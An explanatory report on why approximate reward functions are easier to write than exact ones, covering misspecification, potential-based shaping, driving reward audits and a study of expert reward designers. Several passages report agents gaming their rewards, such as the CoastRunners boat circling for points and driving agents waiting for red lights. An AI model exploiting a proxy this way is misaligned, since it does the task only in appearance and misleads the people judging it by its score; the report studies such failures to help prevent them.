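# Why approximate reward functions are easier to write than exact ones, and how they limit an agent

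## Reward functions, true and approximate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right moves. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The formula that produces the number is the reward function, which a person writes by hand in the classic form of the method. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and chess, drive cars and control robots.

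Ideally, a reward function would capture everything the designer cares about. In practice, designers usually write a simpler one that rewards roughly the right behavior, and the agent trains on that. This report covers why the approximate version is so much easier to write than the exact one, and how far short of the designer's hopes the agent falls as a result.

### How an agent learns from reward

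The usual mathematical description is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each such step. *Of Mice, Men, and Machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its state might be its location and battery charge, and an action might be to move in some direction. The robot gains reward for moving towards the charging station and loses some for making an unnecessary loop. It usually can't predict exactly what an action will lead to, only how likely each possible result is.

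A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. One complete run of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the robot is three moves from its station and the battery is nearly flat. The first two moves each give a reward of −1, and docking on the third gives 10. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. The robot could instead turn aside for a patch of crumbs worth 3 and then stand there with an empty battery, which gives rewards of 3, 0 and 0 and a return of 3, so heading for the station is the better policy. With γ = 0.5, the trip to the station returns only −1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 1, while the crumbs still return 3, so going for the crumbs is better. The discount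 factor is therefore part of the statement of what the designer wants.

Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of the expected return from each state (the state's value), try actions, and shift the policy towards those that did better than the estimate. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return.

### What "exact" can mean

The true reward is the reward function that would express exactly what the designer wants; many papers call it the ground-truth reward. The proxy reward is the one the agent actually trains on. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a definition of when a proxy falls short. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward. The proxy is misspecified if

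J(best policy for the proxy) < J(best policy for the true reward).

Whether a proxy is misspecified depends on the behaviour it produces. A proxy can differ from the true reward at every step and still be well specified, as long as the policy that maximises it is also a best policy under the true reward. Misspecification also depends on the environment, so a formula that is harmless in one simulator may be misspecified in another. Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains proxy reward through behaviour that scores poorly on the true reward.

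The true reward is therefore not a single formula. Doubling every reward, for example, does not change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that a designer can also add a certain kind of bonus without changing the best policy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this result to the full set of changes that preserve the best policies. An exact reward is thus any reward that ranks policies as the designer would. A weaker standard requires only that it rank the right policy first. The difference matters because training often stops before the agent reaches the best policy, and a reward that ranks the right policy first but misranks the rest could steer a partly trained agent badly.

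All of this assumes that a sum of rewards can express the designer's goal. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues quote the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto for it. If it fails for some goal, every reward function for that goal is a proxy.

### Why the approximate version is easier to write

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives an early example of the difficulty, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot might also short an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would have to anticipate every such harm.

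To write the complete reward, the designer has to list every attribute they care about, such as speed or safety, choose a way to measure each one, and weight the measurements so that the formula can trade one against another. The resulting number also has to be right in situations that nobody foresaw.

An attribute missing from the formula has a weight of zero, so any gain on the listed attributes, however small, outweighs any amount of damage to the missing one. Amodei and colleagues make this point when they warn that an agent might cause major disruptions for a tiny advantage at its task.

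An exact reward function can also be hard to write because the goal is hard to measure. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system that should serve its users' well-being. Engineers can't easily measure well-being, so they use clicks or viewing time instead.

Pan and colleagues observe that real tasks involve many goals that often conflict. Writing a reward function means choosing numerical weights for these goals, but most people have never had to decide, for example, how many seconds of cleaning time a scratched wall is worth.

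The demand about unforeseen situations is probably the hardest to meet, because the agent searches for them. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. It might switch off its vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it cannot see through.

A designer who writes a proxy avoids most of this work. They picture a few trajectories, such as the robot cleaning well, dawdling or bumping into a desk, and look for a formula that ranks them correctly. Many formulas do, including short ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that for many tasks a person can readily specify a proxy that reflects the objective in mind but is not robust to the ways an agent might exploit it. Training pushes the agent towards whichever trajectory scores highest, which may well be one the designer never pictured. The proxy is easy to write because it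 only has to rank a few trajectories correctly, and for the same reason a strong optimiser can find others that it ranks wrongly.

A general penalty for changing the environment may well shorten the list, but the designer still has to make the judgements that the list was supposed to contain. Amodei and colleagues describe the difficulties with such a penalty. If it grows with the distance between the present state and the initial one, the robot will also resist changes that other people make. The designer could instead compare the present state with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Someone also has to choose how to measure distance, and that choice could determine whether a room with a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing.

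A better objection is that the list can be short because good behaviour often follows from a few basic aims. The Farama Foundation's *Rewards* page, part of the documentation for a set of simulated driving tasks called highway-env, explains that the project deliberately omits a reward for keeping a safe distance. The agent is expected to keep its distance anyway, since the car in front could brake at any time. This narrows the argument, because a designer needs to list only the attributes that the others fail to secure. But to identify those attributes, the designer has to predict the optimal policy, which depends on the simulator. If the simulated cars in front never braked hard, the best policy would no longer include keeping a safe distance. The page also says that choosing a reward that yields realistic driving is a challenging problem, which the project does not address.

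Others have written very long reward functions. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, an account of an internship at the game company Ubisoft, Brodeur mentions a reward function for driving in a video game that ran to almost 400 lines of code. This is one recollection, and it doesn't show whether that much code was enough.

### Three reasons for settling for a proxy

Designers fall back on proxies for different reasons. Discussions often run these together, although the remedies differ.

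Sometimes nobody can state the true reward, as with the office robot and its innumerable kinds of vase. Faster computers or better sensors do not help, because the missing information is about what people want. Later theorists formalized the designer's task of choosing a proxy as the reward design problem. Inverse reward design is the reverse problem, in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true one.

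In other cases people can recognise what they want when they see it, but checking takes too much time or effort to do often. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from having the wrong objective. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray mobile phones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can ask only occasionally. Similarly, a company could survey some of its recommender system's users about their well-being, whereas it can record clicks automatically and in large numbers. Easier ways to measure, or better choices about when to measure, help with this problem.

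Even when the designer can state and measure the true reward, the agent may be unable to learn from it. A reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. An agent that starts by acting randomly may never reach the goal, in which case every attempt earns 0 and the agent can't tell which attempts were better. Pan and colleagues describe a proxy as "more readily measured or more easily optimized" than the true reward. This description covers true rewards that are hard to measure or hard to learn from, but not goals that nobody can state.

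Some tasks don't need an approximate reward because exact rules define success. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss is the true reward for an agent whose only job is to win. The designer doesn't have to weigh winning against anything else, and the reward is correct in every position that legal play can reach, including positions no human has seen. Checking a formal proof is similar: a program verifies each step and accepts or rejects the whole. These rewards are exact only for what the rules cover. A proof checker establishes that the proof proves the statement as written, but a person still has to make sure that the statement is the one they meant. Both rewards can also be hard to learn from because they are sparse. In Go, for example, the result arrives only at the end of the game.

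### Reward shaping

The standard remedy for a sparse reward is shaping, which adds rewards along the way to guide learning rather than to state the goal. Shaping is easy to get wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In their first attempts, as quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal but lost nothing when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and receiving no penalty on the rest.

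Klassen illustrates the mistake with a numerical example in which the bicycle is on a row of four positions, with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, and the move into the goal has a reward of 100. Suppose each move to the right also gets a bonus of 3. A move right then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so going forward and back gives a total of 1. Without discounting, the agent can therefore always increase its total reward by going forward and back once more before finishing. Adding a penalty of 3 for each move back fixes this, because going forward and back then gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the bonus was added.

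Ng and colleagues turned this repair into a general rule. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from s to s′, replace the reward r by

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the extra terms along a trajectory that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

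The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state until the last. This leaves −Φ(s₀) and a term for the final state, which is zero if the designer sets the potential of final states to zero. (In a task without an end, discounting shrinks that term to zero if the potentials are bounded.) Because the agent has no influence over where it starts, every policy loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

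Suppose the three positions on the vacuum robot's way to the station have potentials 2, 4 and 6, and γ is still 0.9. The rewards −1, −1 and 10 become 0.6, 0.4 and 4, so the return is 0.6 + 0.36 + 3.24 = 4.2, which is the old return of 6.2 minus the starting potential of 2. The return for the detour to the crumbs also drops by 2, from 3 to 1, so going to the station still returns 3.2 more. But the robot now gets a positive reward for its first move in the right direction, so it can start learning before it has ever reached the station.

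Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling, any change to the reward that does not have this form may make the best policy worse, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other bonuses can still be harmless in a given task, but the designer has to check that they are, which is unnecessary when using a potential.

Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, which would make learning easy but which nobody has at the start. A rough estimate will do. In one of the grid mazes from the 1999 paper, where a move succeeds with probability 0.8, the potential is minus the number of squares left to the goal, divided by 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a later proof that, for an agent that stores a separate value for each state, adding a potential Φ is equivalent to starting its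 value estimates at Φ. The potential is therefore a first guess that experience will correct. A bad guess can slow learning down but cannot change which policy is best, so the designer may approximate the potential freely, unlike the part of the reward that states the goal.

In practice the benefit varies. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the method with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and reports only marginal gains in learning speed, although the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to scaling. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed over time, whereas many current systems revise their guidance during training. The guarantee is also relative to the designer's original reward, so if that reward was misspecified, shaping preserves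 the error. Shaping is still common, and even experienced designers add it to tasks that do not need it.

### The CoastRunners boat

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a case involving a proxy they had not written themselves. The company was using CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race, in an internal benchmark of racing games that measured how well learning algorithms perform. They wanted the agent to do what most people take to be the point of the game, which is to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats.

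Clark and Amodei rewarded the agent with the game's score, which the game already computed, so nobody had to write a formula. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. They assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race, which is reasonable for human players because nearly all of them try to finish regardless of points.

The agent had no such habit. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit each one just as it reappeared. Along the way it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course in the normal way. The agent had learned to earn the reward it was given, and anyone who looked only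 at its score would have thought it was an excellent racer.

OpenAI concluded that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants, so designers end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies", which often work well but sometimes do not. The boat is a slightly odd example of this, because the goal of the race is easy to state and anyone watching can tell whether the boat has crossed the line. DeepMind (2020) instead treats the case as a failure of reward shaping. On this reading, the true reward is for finishing, and the rewards for hitting targets along the way changed the best policy because they do not derive from a potential. This fits the behaviour well, since the boat circled in the lagoon much as the bicycle rode in circles, and a potential based on distance along the track would have made the laps worthless. It fits the history less well, because Clark and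 Amodei did not add the targets to speed up learning, but used a score that somebody else had designed for human players.

The difference has some practical importance because a designer who knows that a bonus is only there for guidance can make it safe by putting it into potential form, while one who mistakes the bonus for the goal has no reason to try. Clark and Amodei suggest that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's runs might have stopped the circling, though a person would have had to watch the boat as well as the score.

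## Driving: what a complete reward function would have to contain

Most adults can tell good driving from bad, so driving is a fair test of how hard it is to write down everything a familiar task involves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the reward functions other researchers had published for self-driving cars, then tried to write parts of a reward function themselves. They mostly score whole trips, and a function that does this is called a utility function. When the score comes from a reward function, it is the trip's return.

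### What makes driving hard to specify

Knox and colleagues list many attributes of driving, including progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car, from cyclists to the body that maintains the road. A complete reward function would have to measure and weight each of these.

People also disagree about how much each attribute matters. A passenger may want to arrive quickly, while residents along the route would prefer slow traffic. Manufacturers, taxi companies and regulators have interests too, and the weight each deserves depends on the vehicle and the region. Knox and colleagues conclude that an ideal design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. A single function could let one policy serve many places, but somebody would still have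 to specify how the weights change between them.

Designers have no rigorous way to judge a candidate reward function. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a utility function matches the interests of the people it affects. In practice, designers train an agent, watch it drive and form an opinion. Public benchmarks don't provide a rigorous test either, as Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* when they tested one policy on three of them. In CARLA, a city-driving simulator, running a red light is penalized nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. The scoring in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic, ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise the score.

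Official statistics are even narrower. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. This figure covers only distance and one kind of bad event. A safety driver who takes over at the slightest doubt worsens the figure but probably prevents collisions.

Finally, much of a trip's value comes at the end. An agent that makes ten decisions a second makes 18,000 in a half-hour drive, and a reward for arriving gives it almost no information about which of them helped. Knox and colleagues think this is partly why designers of driving rewards so often use shaping.

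### What the published rewards contained

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at a leading robotics or machine learning venue when they began, and some from respected venues for driving research. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors to fill in missing details. They then applied eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

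"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" first looks for unsafe shaping, which rewards a way of driving instead of its results, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Thirteen of the 19 papers it reviews clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. Of the ten papers it studies closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

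Some of the shaping rewarded cars for overtaking or staying in the middle of the lane, and some penalised them for steering or having the turn signal on. One paper penalised lane changes, which Knox and colleagues point out would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The penalty was only 0.01, in a task where collisions appear to have been impossible, so it probably did little harm there, but reusing such a term elsewhere could be dangerous. The designers of a racing game rewarded cars for staying near the middle of the track, and admitted that the cars did not take the best line, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

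Genuine goals can conflict too. For example, rewarding fuel savings can discourage a burst of acceleration that would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues answer that if the designer weights fuel and crashes correctly, any trade between them that earns the agent more reward also improves the trip overall. With a shaping term, the agent can earn more reward while the trip gets worse.

The next check looks at how each reward function ranks two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked, which nearly everyone would consider better. The returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return. The table shows three of the seven, followed by the two that passed.

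| Published reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving in CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Crossing an intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress, subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely, and subtracts 0.00002 for a collision that wrecks the car. A car that crashes after 500 metres therefore keeps almost all the points it has gained.

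Knox and colleagues assumed route lengths and speeds where papers did not give them, and they left out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. They expect that other assumptions would not change the qualitative results, which is plausible because most of the gaps are wide. But arriving has the highest return in every row of the table, so an agent that can learn to drive safely may do so under any of these rewards. The wrong ranking matters when the agent cannot drive safely, either because it is still a poor driver or because the road is icy and it should stay at home.

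### How much risk a reward accepts

Even if a reward ranks a certain crash below staying parked, it may accept far too high a chance of one. Suppose that arriving earns 1, crashing earns −10 and staying at home earns 0. If the agent arrives with probability p and otherwise crashes, the expected return from driving is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−10) = 11p − 10.

This equals 0, the return for staying at home, when p = 10/11, so the agent should drive if its chance of arriving is any higher. Even with a penalty ten times the size of the prize, the agent should accept a crash risk of up to about 9% per drive.

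Knox and colleagues convert such probabilities into kilometres per collision. At p = 10/11 there are ten successful trips for every crash, and the trip that ends in the crash counts as half a trip, so the car covers 10.5 trip lengths per collision. If each trip is 1 km long, that is one collision every 10.5 km.

The reward for crossing an intersection has these same values of 1 and −10, plus a penalty of 0.01 for every fifth of a second. Waiting out the 20-second time limit therefore costs 1 point, which makes a risky crossing more attractive. With the returns from the table, the indifference point is

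p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835.

This reward favours crossing even if the agent will crash about one time in six. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, that means one collision every 0.11 km. The reward for driving through a crowd is the strictest of the nine, with p = 0.9617 and one collision every 1.02 km. (The appendix prints a return of −515.71 for its crash, but the stated formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to the published result.) The other seven rewards favour driving at any crash rate, because they give a crash a higher return than staying parked.

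For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. The comparison is a little harsh on the reward for the racing game and on tasks set entirely at a junction, where collisions are more likely than on an average stretch of road, but a crash at every sixth crossing would still be unacceptable.

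A designer can't choose the right crash penalty without knowing how long the trips are and what arriving is worth. Suppose arriving is worth 1 and staying at home is worth 0. By the same arithmetic, driving at the drunk teenager's crash rate scores the same as staying at home when the penalty is about 2,000 for trips of 1 km, but only about 200 for trips of 10 km.

A large crash penalty can also keep an agent from learning. A beginner crashes on most drives, so it may correctly conclude that it should never move, and then it gets no practice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Either way, the designer can help the agent learn without weakening the true reward.

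### Loopholes and warning signs

The fourth check is for loopholes in the reward function that the agent has learned to exploit. If a trained car keeps doing something undesirable, the designer can estimate the return of a recorded trip and compare it with the return of the same trip with that behaviour edited out. If the original trip scores higher, the reward is probably encouraging the behaviour. Knox and colleagues found no blatant loopholes in the driving papers and suspect the designers had noticed them during testing and patched them.

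*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler flaw in Roach, a popular reward for the CARLA driving simulator. Roach rewards the car at every step for travelling at a desired speed. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a waiting car receives the full reward. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some agents learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Most eventually stopped, but the final policies still approached green lights more slowly than usual, presumably to catch the red.

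The remaining checks are warnings because each needs further investigation:

- **Missing attributes.** A reward for progress that leaves out passengers may produce violent acceleration.
- **Redundant attributes.** A penalty for collisions and another for repair costs both count damage to the car, so together they may overstate it.
- **Trial-and-error design.** The designer adjusts the reward until the trained agent behaves well, which may fit the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. The authors of eight papers described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had worked this way.
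- **Incomplete description.** Only one of the ten papers fully stated its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip.

### An attempt to write the attributes

Knox and colleagues then tried to define three attributes themselves, starting with progress. The obvious measure is the share of the route completed, which adds up to 1 over a successful trip. But it gives the same average score to a taxi that always stops halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes. A better measure would depend on how useful each drop-off point is to the passenger, which depends on facts the car is unlikely to have, such as whether someone going to a pharmacy needs urgent medicine or only wants a snack.

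The reward function would also need a term for obeying the law. The law already sets penalties, but they include fines, time lost in court and sometimes imprisonment, with no agreed way to convert one into another. They also leave out the burden that offences place on other people and the police. If the designer adds that burden, some of it may be counted twice, because the collision penalty may already include it. The car would also need a coded version of the traffic law and its penalties for every region it drives in.

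It is hard to know what to measure to capture passengers' experience. A record of collisions would miss the fear a driver can cause by braking late but safely. Ratings after each ride would capture some of this, but people report their own experience unreliably and may tire of being asked. Knox and colleagues suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again, but they leave open how to define passengers' experience.

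A designer who has identified all the attributes still has to combine them. Adding them up may be wrong, for example if a trip succeeds only when the car reaches its destination without a collision. Knox and colleagues propose expressing everything in money, to avoid choosing weights for quantities in different units. The utility of a trip would be the expected change in net profit summed over everyone it affects, with non-monetary outcomes priced based on what people would pay for them.

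Some of these prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. By that standard, a trip worth $20 to the passenger justifies a risk of death of at most about 1 in 580,000, which is far lower than a crash rate of 9% of drives.

Measuring outcomes in money gives them a common unit, but the sum still runs over everyone affected, so the designer has to decide who that includes. A poor pedestrian may be able to pay less than a rich one to avoid the same injury, and somebody has to decide whether the injury should then count for less. Knox and colleagues present the use of money as a promising direction but do not build a reward from it.

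### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still write and weight most driving rewards by hand. *LearningFlow* (2025) calls manual design the most common practice, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the typical reward as a weighted sum that gets harder to tune as terms are added. Shaping is also still common. For example, *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines progress, speed and a final reward or penalty with a penalty for straying from the lane center.

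Some groups now use simpler reward functions. Jaeger and colleagues reward the car only for the percentage of the route it completes, reduce that reward while it breaks softer rules such as the speed limit, and end the trip at any collision. On a benchmark with a driving score out of 100, their best policy reached 64, while the older Roach method reached 22. Much of the gain came from training on 30 times as much data, which the simpler reward made possible. When they quadrupled the amount of experience used for each update, the score fell from 34 to 2 with the Roach reward and rose from 21 to 38 with theirs.

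Yet this reward ranks crashing halfway along the route above staying parked. The car that crashes earns 50 points and loses 1, while the parked car earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small so that, early in training, an agent is not punished for starting to drive. A policy that can complete the route safely still earns more by doing so.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoid fixing the weights in advance. Their system, Gigaflow, trains by self-play, in which one policy controls all the traffic. Each simulated driver gets its own random weights for collisions, red lights, comfort and so on, and the policy receives those weights as an input, so the designers can choose a driving style after training. In simulation the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. However, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) observes that this approach moves the design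 effort to choosing the range of weights used in training.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put the policy in a real car. In the version they tested, reaching a waypoint adds 0.25 to the reward and hitting a vehicle at 10 metres per second subtracts 2. On a trip with eight waypoints, ignoring the much smaller terms for lane position and comfort, arriving gives 2, a crash halfway gives 1 − 2 = −1, and staying parked gives 0. The reward therefore favours driving whenever the probability of arriving is above the indifference point of 1/3, even if almost two trips in three end in a crash. The trained policy was far more careful than the reward required, and their better model collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow on CARLA's benchmarks,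 so risk tolerance is a poor predictor of how often a competent agent will crash.

The policy did worse on rules that the reward described badly or left out. It lost points for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues attribute about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to this. Most of the others came from a difference between their definition of running a red light and CARLA's. They gave no penalty at stop lines because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and they did not want the car to stop when nobody was coming. No cars collided in 63 test encounters, but the car on the main road gave way to the one on the side road 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed what happened in only one encounter.

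Others want to rely less on hand-written rewards. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call earlier reward engineering for self-play brittle and labour-intensive. They use a minimal reward for reaching the goal safely and also train the policy to resemble 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use language models to search for a reward function for a racing game.

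### Difficulty or lack of care

The failures that Knox and colleagues counted are weaker evidence that reward functions are hard to write than they first appear. Comparing a crash with a parked car would have shown that a collision penalty of 0.00002 was too small, and correcting it would have taken a minute. An incomplete description of a reward function is also an oversight. The papers were mostly comparing learning methods in simulators, where a reward needs to produce an interesting task and a crash hurts nobody. Knox and colleagues say they do not mean to condemn the work.

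A designer may also choose a small crash penalty deliberately, as Jaeger and colleagues did. The designer may know that a crash is worse than staying parked but choose a reward that an untrained agent can learn from. This is a training problem, and gradually increasing the penalty, as Knox and colleagues propose, might solve it without anyone having to learn more about what people want.

The stronger evidence comes from people who were trying to get the reward right. Knox and colleagues focused on three ordinary attributes and could not define any of them satisfactorily. Sisask and colleagues, who have a real car in mind, propose another penalty that would probably fix the red-light loophole. But they have no general rule for deciding whether a car has yielded at a stop line, which a driving examiner judges many times a day. They suggest learning it from human driving.

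It is harder to say how much a driving agent loses through an incomplete reward. Results from Gigaflow and from Jaeger and colleagues suggest that a rough reward and a lot of training can produce a capable driver, at least in simulation. But the evidence is mostly benchmark scores, which, like the reward, only approximate good driving. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction, so a car that crashes halfway still scores higher than one that never moves.

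## Expert reward designers in a small grid world

Driving has no agreed measure of success, so nobody can say exactly how far a driving reward falls short. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write rewards for a task small enough to have such a measure.

### The task and its exact reward

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 4 × 4 grid, with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls in between. The agent has 200 steps, and at each one it can move to a neighbouring square, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent isn't thirsty, and it prevents hunger for one step. Drinking works only at the water. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

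A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each condition the agent can be in:

- a: hungry and thirsty
- b: hungry but not thirsty
- c: fed but thirsty
- d: fed and not thirsty

The exact reward is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Its undiscounted return is the number of steps the agent spends fed, which is the score Booth and colleagues used to judge the agents. The best policy is to go to the water when thirsty and otherwise go to the food and eat.

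### What the participants wrote

The participants came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. All had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, train some agents, and submit the best combination. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid, which was so hard that Booth and colleagues shrank it for the other 18.

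On average, the participants tried 4.1 different reward functions. Such trial and error is normal in the field. Of 24 practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had used it for their most recent reward function, as had every team in the driving survey that described its process. Only two of the 24 had checked a reward function by using it to score example trajectories.

Almost all the participants (97%) added shaping, although every algorithm on offer could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1] alone. They had some reason to, because their bonus depended on how well the agent did over the whole of its training, and a reward for quenching thirst or a penalty for hunger does help many algorithms learn this task faster. But they could not use potential-based shaping, the safe kind, because it depends on the change from one state to the next and the four numbers they set could depend on only one state.

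Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing its best policy directly, without trial-and-error learning. They counted the reward as valid if this policy kept the agent fed for as many steps as the best policy for the exact reward. 83% of the rewards were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners. The rewards were supposed to work in any layout, so the other 53% failed to encode the task.

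The gap between the layouts is partly due to which ones the participants happened to see. Their notebook drew a new layout for each training run, and four of the 12 possible layouts have food and water in opposite corners. A participant who trained an agent once on their final reward had a two-in-three chance of never seeing it in one of these hard layouts, and could therefore miss faults that appear only there.

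### Scoring states one at a time

Participants wrote invalid rewards mainly because they misunderstood how a learning algorithm uses the numbers. In the transcripts, 83% of them reasoned about how good each condition was compared with the others. But a learning algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mediocre condition that the agent can hold indefinitely may be worth more than an excellent one that it reaches rarely and by giving up some reward. Only 30% of participants mentioned this.

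The participant whom Booth and colleagues call P25 assigned a reward of 1 to the condition P25 thought best, being fed and not thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being both hungry and thirsty. Because P25 thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, being only hungry earned 0.3 and being only thirsty earned −0.35. The best policy for this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the values look like a reasonable description of how pleasant each condition is.

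Booth and colleagues report that outcome without the sums, but a rough calculation from the rules of the task shows how it comes about. Put the food nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the small grid, and ignore discounting. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 at every step. An agent that sets out for the food has a 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% chance of arriving without thirst. Suppose it is lucky. The walk earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The agent then eats until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average. Nine of these earn 1 each, and the last, which leaves it fed but thirsty, earns −0.35. The walk back costs 9, and the first drink earns 0.3. The total is

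2.7 + 9 − 0.35 − 9 + 0.3 = 2.65

over 29 steps. Drinking for 29 steps earns 8.7, more than three times as much. And this was the lucky trip: about 61% of the time the agent gets thirsty on the way out and has to turn back without having eaten. Under the exact reward the same successful trip earns 10, and drinking earns nothing.

P25 ranked the conditions plausibly, but the policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between their rewards. Compared with staying at the water, this agent loses 1.3 on each thirsty step and gains only 0.7 on each good step at the food.

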